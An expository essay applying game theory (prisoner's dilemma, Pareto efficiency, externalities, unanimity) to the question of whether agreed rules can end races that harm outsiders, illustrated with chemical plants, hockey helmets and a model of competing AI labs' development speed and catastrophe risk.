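# Whether mutually agreed rules can end a race when people outside it bear the harm

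## Races, agreements and the people outside them

In a race, each competitor gains by moving faster or taking more risk than the others. Companies race to bring products to market, states race to build weapons, and athletes leave off protective gear that slows them down. Competitors can sometimes agree to hold back, and all of them may be better off if they do. Such an agreement usually also affects other people, who may have had no part in making it. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, explains a good deal about when competitors will agree on a limit, but a limit they agree on may not serve everyone else.

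Suppose two chemical companies, A and B, are each building a plant to make the same new compound. Each can go slow and finish its safety tests before opening, or race and open early, skipping most of the tests. Whichever company opens first takes customers from the other. A person, C, lives beside both sites. A plant that is not fully tested may leak, and C has no say in how fast either company builds. The companies are considering a truce under which both would finish their tests.

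A and B are racers, competitors whose choice of speed or caution affects the race. C is an outsider, someone other than a racer who is affected by the race, or by an agreement to end it, and has not been asked to consent. The truce would be a common rule, a single limit on speed or risk that binds every racer. It would be unilateral restraint if A finished its tests while B remained free to skip them.

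### How to read a payoff table

A payoff table sets out what each person gets from each combination of choices. The economist Thomas Schelling, who shared the Nobel Prize in 2005, thought it probably the theory's great contribution to social science: Schelling (2010), in *Game Theory*, compared it to the equals sign in algebra. The table for the two chemical companies, which will serve as Game 1, has invented numbers:

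| | B goes slow | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slow** | 3, 3, 0 | 1, 4, −4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1, −4 | 2, 2, −8 |

A chooses the row and B chooses the column. Each cell lists the payoffs to A, B and C, in that order, and higher numbers are better. C has no row or column because C makes no choice. C's zero in the first cell is only a baseline for when neither company races. The payoffs already include risk, so the −4 represents the danger of living next to one untested plant, whether or not it ever leaks.

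If B goes slow, A gets 3 by going slow too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by going slow and 2 by racing. Racing gets A one more point in either case, so it is A's dominant choice, the best one whatever B does. B's payoffs mirror A's, so racing is dominant for B too. Both companies therefore race and get 2 each, when the truce would have given them 3 each.

Mistrust plays no part in this result. A would race even if it had a guarantee that B would go slow, since A would then get 4 instead of 3. Each player need only know its own payoffs for the argument to work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) points out. Better communication between the companies would therefore not change their choices by itself.

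The outcome in which both race is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only its own choice. A company that slowed down alone would drop from 2 to 1. The mathematician John Nash, who introduced the idea, proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one such equilibrium, provided that players may choose at random among their options. He also observed that no equilibrium can include a choice that some other choice always beats. Going slow is such a choice in Game 1, so the game has no other equilibrium. A race equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which every racer goes fast.

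### The prisoner's dilemma

For the two racers, Game 1 is a prisoner's dilemma. In the usual story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both get lighter sentences if both stay silent than if both confess. A game is a prisoner's dilemma if its four payoffs rank in this order, from highest to lowest: the temptation of being the only one to defect, the reward for mutual cooperation, the punishment for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone. In Game 1 these are 4, 3, 2 and 1.

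The mathematician Albert Tucker made up the story for an audience of Stanford psychologists, but the game is slightly older. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, of the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The equilibrium was to defect in every round, but the colleagues did not. Nash, commenting on a draft of the report, replied that this did not make defection irrational for people who play only once, because in a long series a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the source for this history, his brief comment anticipated much of the later theory of repeated games. Game 1 is a single decision, so B has no later round in which to respond to A. A real race may have many rounds or be decided by one irreversible lead, and the prediction that everybody races is much more secure in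 the second case.

### Better for whom?

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one member of a group better off and no member worse off. An outcome is Pareto-efficient for a group when no Pareto improvement is feasible. Both terms depend on which group is meant, and failing to specify it causes much confusion about races.

Moving from the race to the truce raises A's and B's payoffs from 2 to 3 each, and C's from −8 to 0. This is a Pareto improvement both for the two racers and for all three people. The race equilibrium is therefore inefficient for either group, and the case for ending it is easy to make.

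However, an efficient outcome can still be bad for some of those it affects. If only A races, the payoffs are 4, 1 and −4, which is very bad for B and bad for C. Yet this outcome is Pareto-efficient for all three, because A gets its highest payoff there and would do worse in any other cell. (This assumes the four cells are the only possible outcomes. There would be more if B or C could pay A to slow down.) Three of the four outcomes in Game 1 are therefore efficient for the whole group, and the exception is the one the companies actually reach.

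They end up there because of an externality, an effect of someone's action on others that the actor neither pays for nor is paid for. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) calls the effect of a person's choice on that person's own payoff an "internality", and describes the prisoner's dilemma as a situation in which the internality and the externality have opposite signs and the externality is larger. In Game 1, when a company switches from going slow to racing, it gains 1, its rival loses 2, and C loses 4, whatever the rival is doing.

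Each company's restraint is thus worth more to its rival than to itself, so the truce is an ordinary trade in which A holds back in exchange for B holding back. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one, and each would most like to have both. If each values the other's cap at twice their own, every payoff in their exchange is exactly one point lower than the racers' corresponding payoff in Game 1.

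C is not a party to the truce in Game 1, which protects C only as a by-product. A and B find the truce worth signing because of the loss of 2 that each inflicts on the other. The loss of 4 that each inflicts on C does not affect their decision, and their reasoning would be the same if C's payoffs were left out. If two racing plants brought C a benefit of 8 instead of a harm of 8, A and B would want the same truce for the same reasons, and it would make C worse off.

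### Promises and binding agreements

Competitors can know that a truce would help and still fail to reach one. Schelling's paper opens with professional ice hockey around 1969, when Teddy Green had just suffered a severe head injury and most players still skated without helmets. One player admitted that this was foolish, but said he didn't wear a helmet "because the other guys don't". He added that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. Another, Don Awrey, was so shaken by Green's injury that he announced he would wear a helmet from then on, whatever anyone said, but Schelling notes that television viewers knew he did not. According to a 2005 column in the Taipei Times, players voting in secret ballots almost always favoured a helmet rule, even though they would not wear helmets on their own.

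The players wanted the league to provide a binding agreement, one that somebody would enforce. Game theorists classify games by whether the players can make such an agreement. Nash called a game cooperative if the players can talk, form coalitions and rely on an umpire to enforce what they have agreed. In a non-cooperative game, each player acts alone. A promise that nobody enforces does not make a game cooperative. Alignment Forum's *Moloch*, an encyclopedia entry on competitions that leave everyone worse off, gives the example of scientists who spend more and more time on grant applications to keep up with one another. If they all promised to cap their hours, each would still have a reason to exceed the cap.

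In Game 1, a large enough fine turns a promise into a binding agreement. Suppose an umpire fines any company that races. With a fine of 2, A gets 2 from racing if B goes slow and 0 if B races, compared with 3 and 1 from going slow. Going slow is now the dominant choice. Any fine above 1 has this effect, and nobody pays it if it deters both companies from racing.

The umpire may cost something, though. If the payoffs are in money, the truce is worth 1 to each company, so together they would spend at most 2 on enforcement. An umpire who cost 5 would be worth hiring for all three as a group, since C alone gains 8, but the two companies would not hire one. Even though everyone here wants the truce, the companies will spend less on securing it than it is worth to everyone the race affects.

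Developers of advanced AI describe their own position in much the same terms. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, writes that even if all the companies agree that a slowdown would be safer, none wants to go first. In September, Anthropic's head, Amodei, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to admitting outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, but held that limits on the rate of progress would need coordination across the industry. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI also called for a slowdown that month, and the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that the industry's proposals all depended on mutual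 collaboration.

These statements are good evidence of how the racers see their incentives, but weaker evidence of what those incentives are, since a company that would rather not slow down has a strong reason to say that it cannot slow down alone. The true payoffs may also differ from those of Game 1. In the model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two profit-seeking firms hold back without a contract if the danger they share is great enough.

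### Accepted, kept, and good for everyone

People who argue about whether to end a race often treat several disagreements as one. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter of a negotiated pause between the United States and China asks whether the opponent thinks China would never agree, or would sign and then cheat. The opponent only repeats that a unilateral pause would be a disaster, which the supporter has granted from the start. Whether China would agree and whether it would comply are separate questions, and there is a third about the people outside the negotiations.

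Whether a racer would accept a rule depends on what it expects to happen without one. A would get 3 from the truce and 2 from the race, so it signs. But if B's insurer already insists on full safety tests, A expects to race alone and get 4, so it refuses. Everyone whose signature the rule needs must accept it, which in Game 1 means A and B but not C.

After signing, each company still scores 4 by cheating on a partner that complies, compared with 3 if both comply, so even a rule that both welcomed can collapse within a week. Whether companies keep to the rule depends largely on whether others can detect cheating. A referee can easily see that a hockey player isn't wearing a helmet, but it is harder for outsiders to tell whether a company has finished its safety tests. Schelling remarks that people cannot reveal some choices even when they want to.

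Answering the third question, whether the rule is good for everyone affected, requires counting everyone's payoffs, including those of people who will never sign anything. Racers negotiating with each other have no particular reason to consider outsiders' payoffs. The same gap appears in formal work on AI. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates the pace that would be best for competing laboratories jointly, and notes that the calculation excludes losses outside the laboratories. A rule can be ideal for all the racers and still be too lax or too strict for people outside the race.

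With an umpire, the truce in Game 1 passes all three tests. Both companies sign, neither gains by cheating, and C is safer. This works because A's and B's interests align with each other and with C's, but those interests can also conflict. One racer may expect to win and prefer the race to any truce. Both racers may prefer the race, leaving C as the only one who wants a rule. Or C may need what the race produces, so that a truce between the racers harms C. Games 2 and 3 change a few of the payoffs to create such conflicts.

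## Why a Pareto-efficient outcome can still be changed by agreement

A short argument seems to show that no agreement can end a race whose outcome is Pareto-efficient. It has two premises:

1. (Consent) People agree to a change only if none of them expects it to leave them worse off.
2. (Efficiency) Any change from a Pareto-efficient outcome that makes one person better off makes someone else worse off.

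The sceptic concludes that somebody will always refuse, so people can never agree their way out of an efficient outcome.

Both premises are hard to dispute. The premise about consent assumes little more than that people look after their own interests when they sign agreements, and the premise about efficiency follows from the definition. In *Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality*, the economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962) warn against confusing efficient situations with changes that harm nobody, and point out that a change away from an efficient situation must harm someone.

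Even so, the conclusion does not follow. Consent concerns the people who sign, while Efficiency concerns everyone in the group for which the outcome is efficient. The loser may be somebody whom nobody asked. To reach the conclusion, the sceptic needs one more premise:

3. (Inclusion) Everyone whom the change affects must agree to it.

If a club's rules affect only its members and can be changed only by a unanimous vote, the club satisfies Inclusion, and the sceptic is right about it. Races seldom satisfy Inclusion. In Game 1, for example, the two chemical companies can agree to a truce without C's signature.

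*The Pointlessness of Pareto* (1991), by the Yale legal scholar Calabresi, comes closest in print to defending the sceptical argument. Calabresi reads the Pareto test as requiring unanimity. If a change would hurt nobody, he reasons, nobody would object to it, so people would already have made it. He counts anything that has stopped them, such as ignorance or the trouble of negotiating, as a transaction cost, and argues that transaction costs limit what a society can achieve just as its technology does. He concludes that a society is always at an efficient point or about to reach one, and that any further move either hurts someone or depends on an innovation that widens what is possible.

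On this view, even the race in Game 1 is efficient if the only available umpire charges more than the companies will pay. But if a cheaper umpire becomes available the following week, the companies will sign the truce. An outcome is "efficient" in Calabresi's sense when people have not yet found a change they all accept, and they may still find one later. Calabresi does not deny this. He concludes that the Pareto test is useless as a guide to policy, and that anyone who proposes a change has to argue about who should bear the losses.

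### What a group can agree to leave

Let S be a group of people, let e be an equilibrium, and let u<sub>i</sub>(x) be person i's payoff in outcome x. Suppose the members of S can bring about another outcome x by acting together, without anyone else's help, and all agree to do so.

Every member consented, so u<sub>i</sub>(x) ≥ u<sub>i</sub>(e) for everyone in S. Somebody must have wanted the change, so the inequality is strict for at least one member. The move from e to x is then a Pareto improvement for S, which means e was inefficient for S. A group can therefore agree to leave an equilibrium only if the equilibrium is inefficient for that group.

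Let N be everyone affected, including the members of S, and suppose e is efficient for N. The move to x makes some member of S better off, so it must make some member of N worse off. That person cannot belong to S, because nobody in S is worse off. So if an equilibrium is efficient for everyone affected, any change that benefits some members of a group and harms none of them must harm someone outside the group.

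The proof does not show that a group with something to gain will reach an agreement. Calabresi notes that people sometimes turn down a change that would benefit them because accepting it would mean giving up a bargaining chip. The economist Kenneth Arrow makes a similar point about relations between states in *The Organization of Economic Activity* (1969), remarking that mutually advantageous agreements often fail because each party tries to take as much of the common gain as it can. A truce between the racers is possible only if the race is inefficient for them, but that inefficiency does not guarantee a truce.

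### Game 2: racers who prefer the race

Suppose early supplies of the new compound lead customers to redesign their products around it, so the whole market grows if both plants open early. The companies now do better if both race than if both go slow, but C, who lives beside both plants, still bears the harm.

| | B goes slow | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slow** | 2, 2, 0 | 1, 4, −4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1, −4 | 3, 3, −8 |

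Racing raises a company's score from 2 to 4 if its rival holds back, and from 1 to 3 if its rival races. Both therefore race, as in Game 1. But in Game 1 racing raised a company's score by 1 and reduced its rival's score by 2, whereas here it raises the company's score by 2 and reduces its rival's by 1. Under a truce each company would give up 2 points to avoid losing 1, so both refuse. An umpire who could enforce a truce wouldn't help, because neither company wants to agree to one. Game theorists call this pattern of payoffs deadlock.

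The race is efficient, both for A and B alone and for all three, because every other cell gives A or B less than 3. Yet the three payoffs add up to −2 in the race and 4 under the truce. Moving to the truce would save C 8 points, while the companies would lose 2 between them. The Pareto test ignores this difference in size. It also cannot rank the two outcomes, because the truce is efficient too, since C would do worse in any other cell. Hammond (2007), in *History*, observes that dictatorship, slavery and starvation can all be Pareto-efficient.

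In Game 2 the sceptic correctly predicts that the companies will not agree to leave the race. The explanation, though, is that the race is efficient for the two companies, and its being efficient for all three adds nothing. If C moved away, A and B would refuse the truce just the same. (C might offer to pay them to slow down, but that possibility is missing from the table.)

### Game 3: a truce at C's expense

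Now suppose the compound is a medicine, the plants are harmless, and C is a patient who suffers more the longer the medicine takes to arrive. The companies' payoffs are the same as in Game 1. A payoff of zero for C now means getting the medicine as early as possible.

| | B goes slow | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slow** | 3, 3, −5 | 1, 4, −2 |
| **A races** | 4, 1, −2 | 2, 2, 0 |

The race is C's best outcome, so any change from it harms C, which makes the race Pareto-efficient for the three players together. It also has the highest total payoff, 4 compared with 1 under the truce. For A and B alone, however, the race is inefficient, because each would get 3 instead of 2 if both went slow. If they can find an umpire, they will sign a truce, and C will lose 5. Consent and Efficiency both hold in Game 3, but agreement still changes the outcome because A and B don't need C's signature.

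Cartels are a familiar real example. Arrow attributes them to bargaining costs that are low among producers but high between producers and their customers.

Buchanan and Tullock give an example in which an agreement between two people makes their community of three poorer overall. Each person starts with a third of the wealth. The local roads need no repair, so money spent on them yields benefits worth only five-sixths of its cost. The starting position is therefore efficient. But decisions are made by majority vote, so two of the three can tax everyone and spend the proceeds on their own two roads. Each of the two ends up with 5/12 of the original wealth, a gain of 1/12, and the third person ends up with nothing. The two voters need a constitution that lets them tax the third, but the companies in Game 3 need no such power because C already depends on what they do.

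Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *The Rule of Unanimity*, complain that the literature on externalities dealt almost entirely with costs imposed on others by private actions rather than by collective decisions. A minority harmed by a decision it cannot prevent or claim compensation for suffers an externality in the ordinary sense. The truce in Game 3 has the same effect, since it stops A and B from harming each other but harms C.

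In some situations, an agreement of this sort can change any efficient outcome. Arrow imagines three people who can work alone or together. One person alone can produce 1 unit, two together can produce 4, and all three together can produce 5, so any full division of the 5 units is efficient. For no pair to gain by leaving, each pair would have to receive at least 4, which would take 6 units in all. Since there are only 5, some pair can always gain by leaving. If the three divide the 5 equally, for example, each gets 1⅔, but two of them can leave and get 2 each, while the third gets 1. Arrow adds that the three may still stay together if they foresee that any breakaway pair could itself break up, but then they stay because of that foresight and not because the outcome is efficient.

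Real races can have features of both Game 2 and Game 3. The common rule that Gan calculates for AI laboratories leaves out both outsiders' losses and consumer surplus, the benefit that customers get from the models beyond what they pay. Counting the losses would favour a slower pace than the one that is best for the laboratories, and counting the consumer surplus would favour a faster one. Every laboratory would gain from the rule, but this does not show whether the losses or the surplus matters more.

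### What counts as a feasible change

Whether an outcome is efficient depends on which alternatives are possible, and a payoff table lists only a few of them. If people can pay one another in the same units as the payoffs in the table, only the outcomes with the highest total payoff are efficient. From any other outcome, the people who gain by moving to one with a higher total can compensate those who lose and still have something left. Buchanan and Tullock use this condition, counting an outcome as efficient when its gains add up to at least as much as everybody could obtain by acting as a single coalition.

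By this standard, the race in Game 2 is inefficient because its total is −2, compared with 4 under the truce. The outcome of Game 1 in which A races alone is also inefficient, with a total of 1 compared with 6 under the truce. But the race in Game 3 has the highest total, so it remains efficient even if the three can pay one another freely. A and B can still agree to leave it if they negotiate without C.

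Lotteries also enlarge the set of alternatives. Suppose racing alone in Game 2 paid 6 instead of 4. Every cell other than the race would still leave at least one company with less than 3, so the race would still be efficient if the companies had to settle on a single cell. But they could toss a coin to decide which of them races while the other holds back. Each would then expect 3.5, the average of 6 and 1, and C would expect −4 instead of −8. All three would prefer the coin toss to the race. The company that lost the toss would get 1 by holding back but 3 by racing, so the arrangement works only if it is binding.

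Delays, inspections, shared ownership and many other arrangements could add further options to the table. Calling a real race efficient means that none of them would help anyone without hurting someone else. That is a very strong claim, and the sceptic can't establish it merely by showing that one proposed truce has a loser.

### Worse off than what?

The Consent premise compares an agreement with what would happen without it, while the Efficiency premise compares a change with the present outcome. If what would happen without the agreement differs from the present outcome, an agreement can make people worse off than they are now even though all of them have signed it.

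Suppose a government threatens to close both companies' plants in Game 2 unless they accept a truce. Each company was getting 3 from the race, but it would get 2 from the truce and nothing if the plants closed, so both sign. The result about groups still holds, because the threat has changed the equilibrium. Refusing to sign now leads to closure instead of the race. But the race was efficient for the companies, and an agreement they both signed has ended it. People may disagree about whether signing under threat is consent. If it is not, the sceptic's conclusion covers only agreements made without threats, which excludes many treaties and settlements.

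Racers can make threats too. In Game 3, A and B gain 2 between them from the truce, and C loses 5, so C would pay them something over 2 to go on racing. All three would prefer this deal to the truce, but C would be paying for something it used to get free. The person facing the tax in the roads example is in the same position. To match what the other two would gain from the project, he must give them a sixth of the community's wealth, which is half of his own, and Buchanan and Tullock predict that he will.

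Legal rights also determine where negotiation starts. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock discuss a factory whose smoke damages nearby houses. They argue that if the damage is real and negotiation costs nothing, everyone can agree to some scheme for stopping it. Their example is a tax on the owners of the damaged houses to pay for the factory's smoke-abatement equipment. This assumes that the factory may emit smoke until somebody pays it to stop. If the householders had a right to clean air, the factory would have to buy their permission before emitting any smoke.

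Game 2 gives opposite results under the two rules. If the companies may race unless they agree otherwise, the race is the starting point, and they won't consent to leave it. If C may forbid an untested plant, the truce is the starting point. Racing would gain the companies only 2 between them and lose C 8, so they could not offer C enough to get its permission. The payoffs are the same under both rules, and both starting points are efficient when nobody can make side payments, so the outcome depends on whose consent is needed.

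Critics have long objected that a unanimity requirement favours those who are content with the status quo. Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, take the objection seriously, but reply that anyone who rejects the status quo as a baseline needs some other standard for judging it, and that Buchanan doubted whether any such standard exists apart from agreement. This is a fair challenge to the critics, but it does little to help C. Munger and Vanberg also note that Buchanan's theory treats the whole political community as parties to the agreement, so there are no third parties for it to harm. The theory therefore assumes Inclusion, which may be a reasonable idealisation of a constitution but does not describe a contract between two companies.

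### Before or after the racers know who leads

A racer's willingness to sign also depends on what it knows when the others ask. Suppose A and B in Game 1 learn that one of their two designs has a fault, but not which one. The fault will hold one company back, and it will get 1, while the other will race alone and get 4. Each company therefore expects 2.5 and prefers the truce, which gives 3. A month later, engineers find the fault in B's design. A now expects 4 and refuses the same truce.

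The outcome in which A races alone is efficient, but a month earlier neither company knew which of them would lead, and that gamble was inefficient for both. So even if no agreement could change an outcome once the lead is known, everybody might have agreed to rule it out beforehand.

Buchanan and Tullock base their theory of constitutions on this kind of uncertainty. People choosing a voting rule do not know which side they will be on in later votes, so they can all accept a rule under which each will sometimes lose. In the roads example, if no one yet knows who will be in the majority and each person has a two-thirds chance of being a winner, each expects two-thirds of 5/12, or 5/18, from the project. This is less than the 6/18 each would keep without it. All three would therefore vote in advance to forbid such projects, although two of them would favour one once they knew they were in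 the majority.

Another of their examples is itself a race, in which many owners hold drilling rights over a common pool of oil and each loses when the others pump. An owner whose equipment is more modern than most may welcome some collective limit on drilling but still vote against the quota the majority chooses, because he already knows a different quota would suit him better.

Companies that agree on rules early may be unsure which of them will lead, and this uncertainty gives them a reason to treat each other fairly. It gives them no reason to treat C fairly, because each is quite sure that it is not C. In Game 3, the uncertainty could even make matters worse for C by helping A and B settle on the truce before either has a lead to protect. The neighbours and patients would benefit from this sort of impartiality only if the people choosing the rule did not know whether they would be racers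 or outsiders.

### Why competitive markets are a different case

Some scepticism about truces comes from the first welfare theorem in economics. As Hammond states it, perfectly competitive and complete markets produce Pareto-efficient allocations. A race looks like intense competition, and if competition is efficient, an agreement to soften it must hurt somebody.

In the standard proof, suppose some other feasible allocation made one person better off and nobody worse off. The person who is better off must be getting goods they could not afford at current prices, or they would have bought them already. Everyone else must be getting goods worth at least what they spend now. This step needs the mild assumption, which Hammond mentions, that people always have some small change in consumption that they would prefer. In total, the new allocation is worth more than everything people now have to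 spend, including firms' profits. But firms are already choosing the most profitable production at those prices, so the economy cannot produce anything worth more, and the supposed improvement is impossible.

The proof depends on an assumption that Arrow calls the universality of markets. Under this assumption, a person's well-being depends only on what that person buys at the going prices, and the production choices open to a firm do not depend on what others decide. Unpriced externalities violate this assumption. In Game 1, C would prefer to live beside tested plants, but nobody sells that safety. The step from "would prefer it" to "could not afford it" therefore fails for C. It also fails for A and B, because each suffers from the other's racing and has no market in which to buy restraint.

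Arrow shows that the theorem still holds with externalities if every one of them is priced in a competitive market. He treats the effect of one person's consumption of one good on one other person as a separate commodity, so n people and m goods give n × n × m such commodities. With these markets, C would buy A's caution from A, and B would buy it separately.

Arrow gives two reasons why such markets rarely exist. The first is that a seller has to be able to withhold the product from people who do not pay, but A cannot make its plant safe for C while leaving it dangerous for the house next door. The second is that each market would have only one buyer and one seller, so competition would not push the price towards an efficient level. His example is a lighthouse that only one ship approaches at a time. The keeper could easily switch off the light for a ship that hasn't paid, but the keeper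 and the captain would still have to haggle over the price.

Arrow adds that when markets are universal, a competitive equilibrium has a stronger property than Pareto efficiency. No group of people could all do better by withdrawing and using only their own resources, which Pareto efficiency alone does not guarantee. But Arrow does not think markets are universal in practice, because most transactions concerning the future have no market today. This matters for a race, which is largely about the future.

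Later work weakened the case for efficiency further. Economists had usually ignored effects that one person has on another only through prices, because buyers lose what sellers gain from a higher price. Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, show that these effects matter when information is imperfect or some markets are missing, which they take to be true of practically all economies. Equilibria in these economies are generally not even constrained efficient, meaning efficient given the information and markets that exist, so taxes and subsidies could make everyone better off.

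Their test is to introduce a small tax, compensate every household so that its well-being stays the same, and see whether the government has money left over. Starting from an economy without taxes, the change in the government's surplus R as the tax t rises is

dR/dt = Π − B.

A tax can change things that people and firms take as given, such as pollution or the average quality of goods on sale. Π is the effect of these changes on profits, and B is the extra spending households then need to be as well off as before. Unless Π and B cancel exactly, a small tax or a small subsidy produces a surplus, so the original equilibrium was inefficient. For example, if buyers can observe only the average quality of goods on sale, any small tax that raises that average is beneficial.

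Calabresi holds that every society is efficient given its constraints, while Greenwald and Stiglitz hold that hardly any economy is. They disagree largely about what counts as a constraint. Greenwald and Stiglitz include missing information and missing markets, but they set aside the political process needed to enact a tax. They acknowledge in a footnote that critics may therefore deny that they have shown an improvement is possible. Calabresi would include the cost of getting the tax enacted.

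Greenwald and Stiglitz also assume competitive firms that take prices as given. Neither their model nor the welfare theorem covers a race between a few large companies, each able to change what the others earn. We therefore can't use either result to determine whether a particular race is efficient, for the racers or for anyone else. That depends on how much each racer gains from its own speed and loses from its rivals' speed.

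## Whether racers would gain from a common rule

Racers want a common rule when each loses more from its rivals' speed than it gains from its own, as in Game 1 but not Game 2. Gan's model of competing AI labs can be used to calculate both quantities from stated assumptions, and so to examine how much the labs would gain from slowing down together.

### What a lab gains and risks by going faster

The race in the model begins when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning, and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N labs chooses what share x of its computing power to use for making its models more capable, and keeps that share fixed throughout. Another 5% goes to safety research and the rest serves customers. A lab with a higher x finishes sooner but has less time for safety research.

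A lab's expected payoff is

U = e<sup>−H̄</sup> × e<sup>−rT</sup> × (B + pΠ).

The first factor is the probability that no catastrophe happens. H(x) is the cumulative hazard when every lab chooses x, meaning the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A rate of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−0.12</sup>, or about 11%. If the labs choose different shares, the hazard H̄ is the average of their values of H. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake, so every lab's payoff contains the same H̄.

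The second factor reduces the value of a late arrival. T(x) is the number of months a lab takes to finish, and r is the monthly discount rate.

The last factor is the value of a surviving lab. It is worth B whatever happens in the market, and with probability p it also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e<sup>κ</sup>, where κ measures how sensitive the contest is to speed. Only relative dates affect the chance of winning the prize, so it would not change for any lab if they all finished a month earlier.

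### The value of a month

Slower development is not always safer. Gan distinguishes the danger of using a model of a given capability, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a more capable one, which builds up with each advance. Safety knowledge reduces both. In Gan's numbers, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each stage, but it also spends longer there, which gives the danger from use more time to build up.

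Gan calls the net effect the value of a month:

V(x) = H′(x) / τ(x).

Here H′(x) is the extra hazard from a small increase in research, and τ(x) is the number of months the same increase saves. V is the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay avoids. When labs use half their computing power for research, the knowledge from an extra month removes 10.8% of hazard and the longer exposure adds 2.6%, which leaves V at about 8.3% a month after rounding. Because V measures hazard rather than probability, a month's delay lowers a 75% chance of catastrophe by about 2 percentage points, not 8.3.

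If labs learned nothing from safety research, V would be negative at every speed, and even perfectly coordinated labs would have no reason to slow down. The argument for a truce therefore depends on labs learning something useful during the delay. With Gan's learning rate, V is positive and falls as the labs slow down, so the first months of delay avoid the most danger. Labs keep slowing down until another month of delay is no longer worth it to them, and they reach that point after much less delay when they race than when they act together.

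### Where racing labs stop slowing down

Suppose a common rule makes every lab use the same x. Nobody can get ahead, and one of them wins the prize whatever the speed, so their combined payoff is

e<sup>−H(x)</sup> × e<sup>−rT(x)</sup> × (Π + NB).

A small increase in x changes the logarithm of this payoff by −H′ + rτ per unit of research. The labs do best where the two terms cancel, which means H′/τ = r, or

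V = r.

They accept another month of delay as long as it avoids more hazard than the month costs them in discounting.

Now suppose each lab chooses for itself and all start level. If one lab speeds up slightly, three things change in the logarithm of its payoff:

- The hazard costs it H′/N, because it is only one of N sources of danger.
- Earlier arrival gains it rτ in discounting, all of which it keeps.
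- Its chance of the prize rises by κτp(1 − p). With p = 1/N, this raises its payoff by a proportion κτ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to win.

In equilibrium the cost equals the gains, so H′/N = rτ + κτ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N/τ gives

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With a single lab, the right-hand side is r, and each additional lab raises it. The amount above r is the sum of two terms. Gan calls the first, (N − 1)r, the hazard externality, which arises because a lab ignores the danger it creates for the others. The second, κ(N − 1)π, is the contest, which arises because a lab hopes to take the prize from the others. Safety audits that don't limit speed change neither term.

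### How much the labs would gain

Gan's main calibration has three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month and a prize worth half of the total stake. With κ at 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Under a common rule, the labs keep slowing until V falls to 0.25% a month. Racing labs stop slowing when V is about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times as high. That threshold is the sum of 0.25% for discounting, 0.5% for the hazard externality and 7.5% for the contest.

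| | Computing power spent on research | Months to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| They race, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Best common rule that delays arrival by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Best common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The common rule raises the labs' chance of survival from 25% to 94%. Waiting 51 months longer reduces the value of what they win by about 12%. Together, these effects multiply their expected payoff by about 3.3. This is Game 1 with a far larger reward for cooperating. Three labs that believed these numbers would all want to sign, but each would also gain by secretly speeding up afterwards.

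The numbers describe a scenario, though, and are not estimates. Gan takes the number of labs, the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The same example gives a 40% chance of catastrophe under a government cap on risk, which Gan uses to set how fast the labs learn about safety. Gan assumes the discount rate and the size of the prize, and also assumes that the danger is split equally between its two kinds and that three quarters of it lies in the second half of the capability range.

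The racing speed is an assumption too. Gan assumes that racing labs will spend half their computing power on research, then picks the κ that produces this result. The 50% is therefore not a prediction, and the contest's 7.5 points are whatever was needed to reach it. The exercise does show that if the danger is this great and labs still go this fast, impatience and ignored harm to rivals explain less than a tenth of the hurdle, and something else must explain the rest.

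The gain from a rule depends less on the fit. If the period lasts nine months instead of 18, no value of κ makes labs choose 50%. With κ still at 0.075, labs put as much as they can into research, and the probability of catastrophe is 77%. The best common rule still reduces this to about 10%.

### The prize and the shared danger

The best policy depends on whether labs race mainly for the prize or mainly because they ignore the danger they pose to one another. Making leadership less valuable would slow them down if the prize is the main cause, but if the ignored danger is, it would work better to make each lab responsible for all the damage it might do.

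Gan measures this by removing one cause at a time. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. But if each lab first has to count all the danger it creates, its hurdle drops to 2.75% a month and the probability to 33%, and removing the contest afterward accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%.

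The order matters so much because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates acts as though every benefit of speed, including the prize, were three times as large. Dealing with either cause would therefore help a lot, and the 91% figure alone overstates the prize's role.

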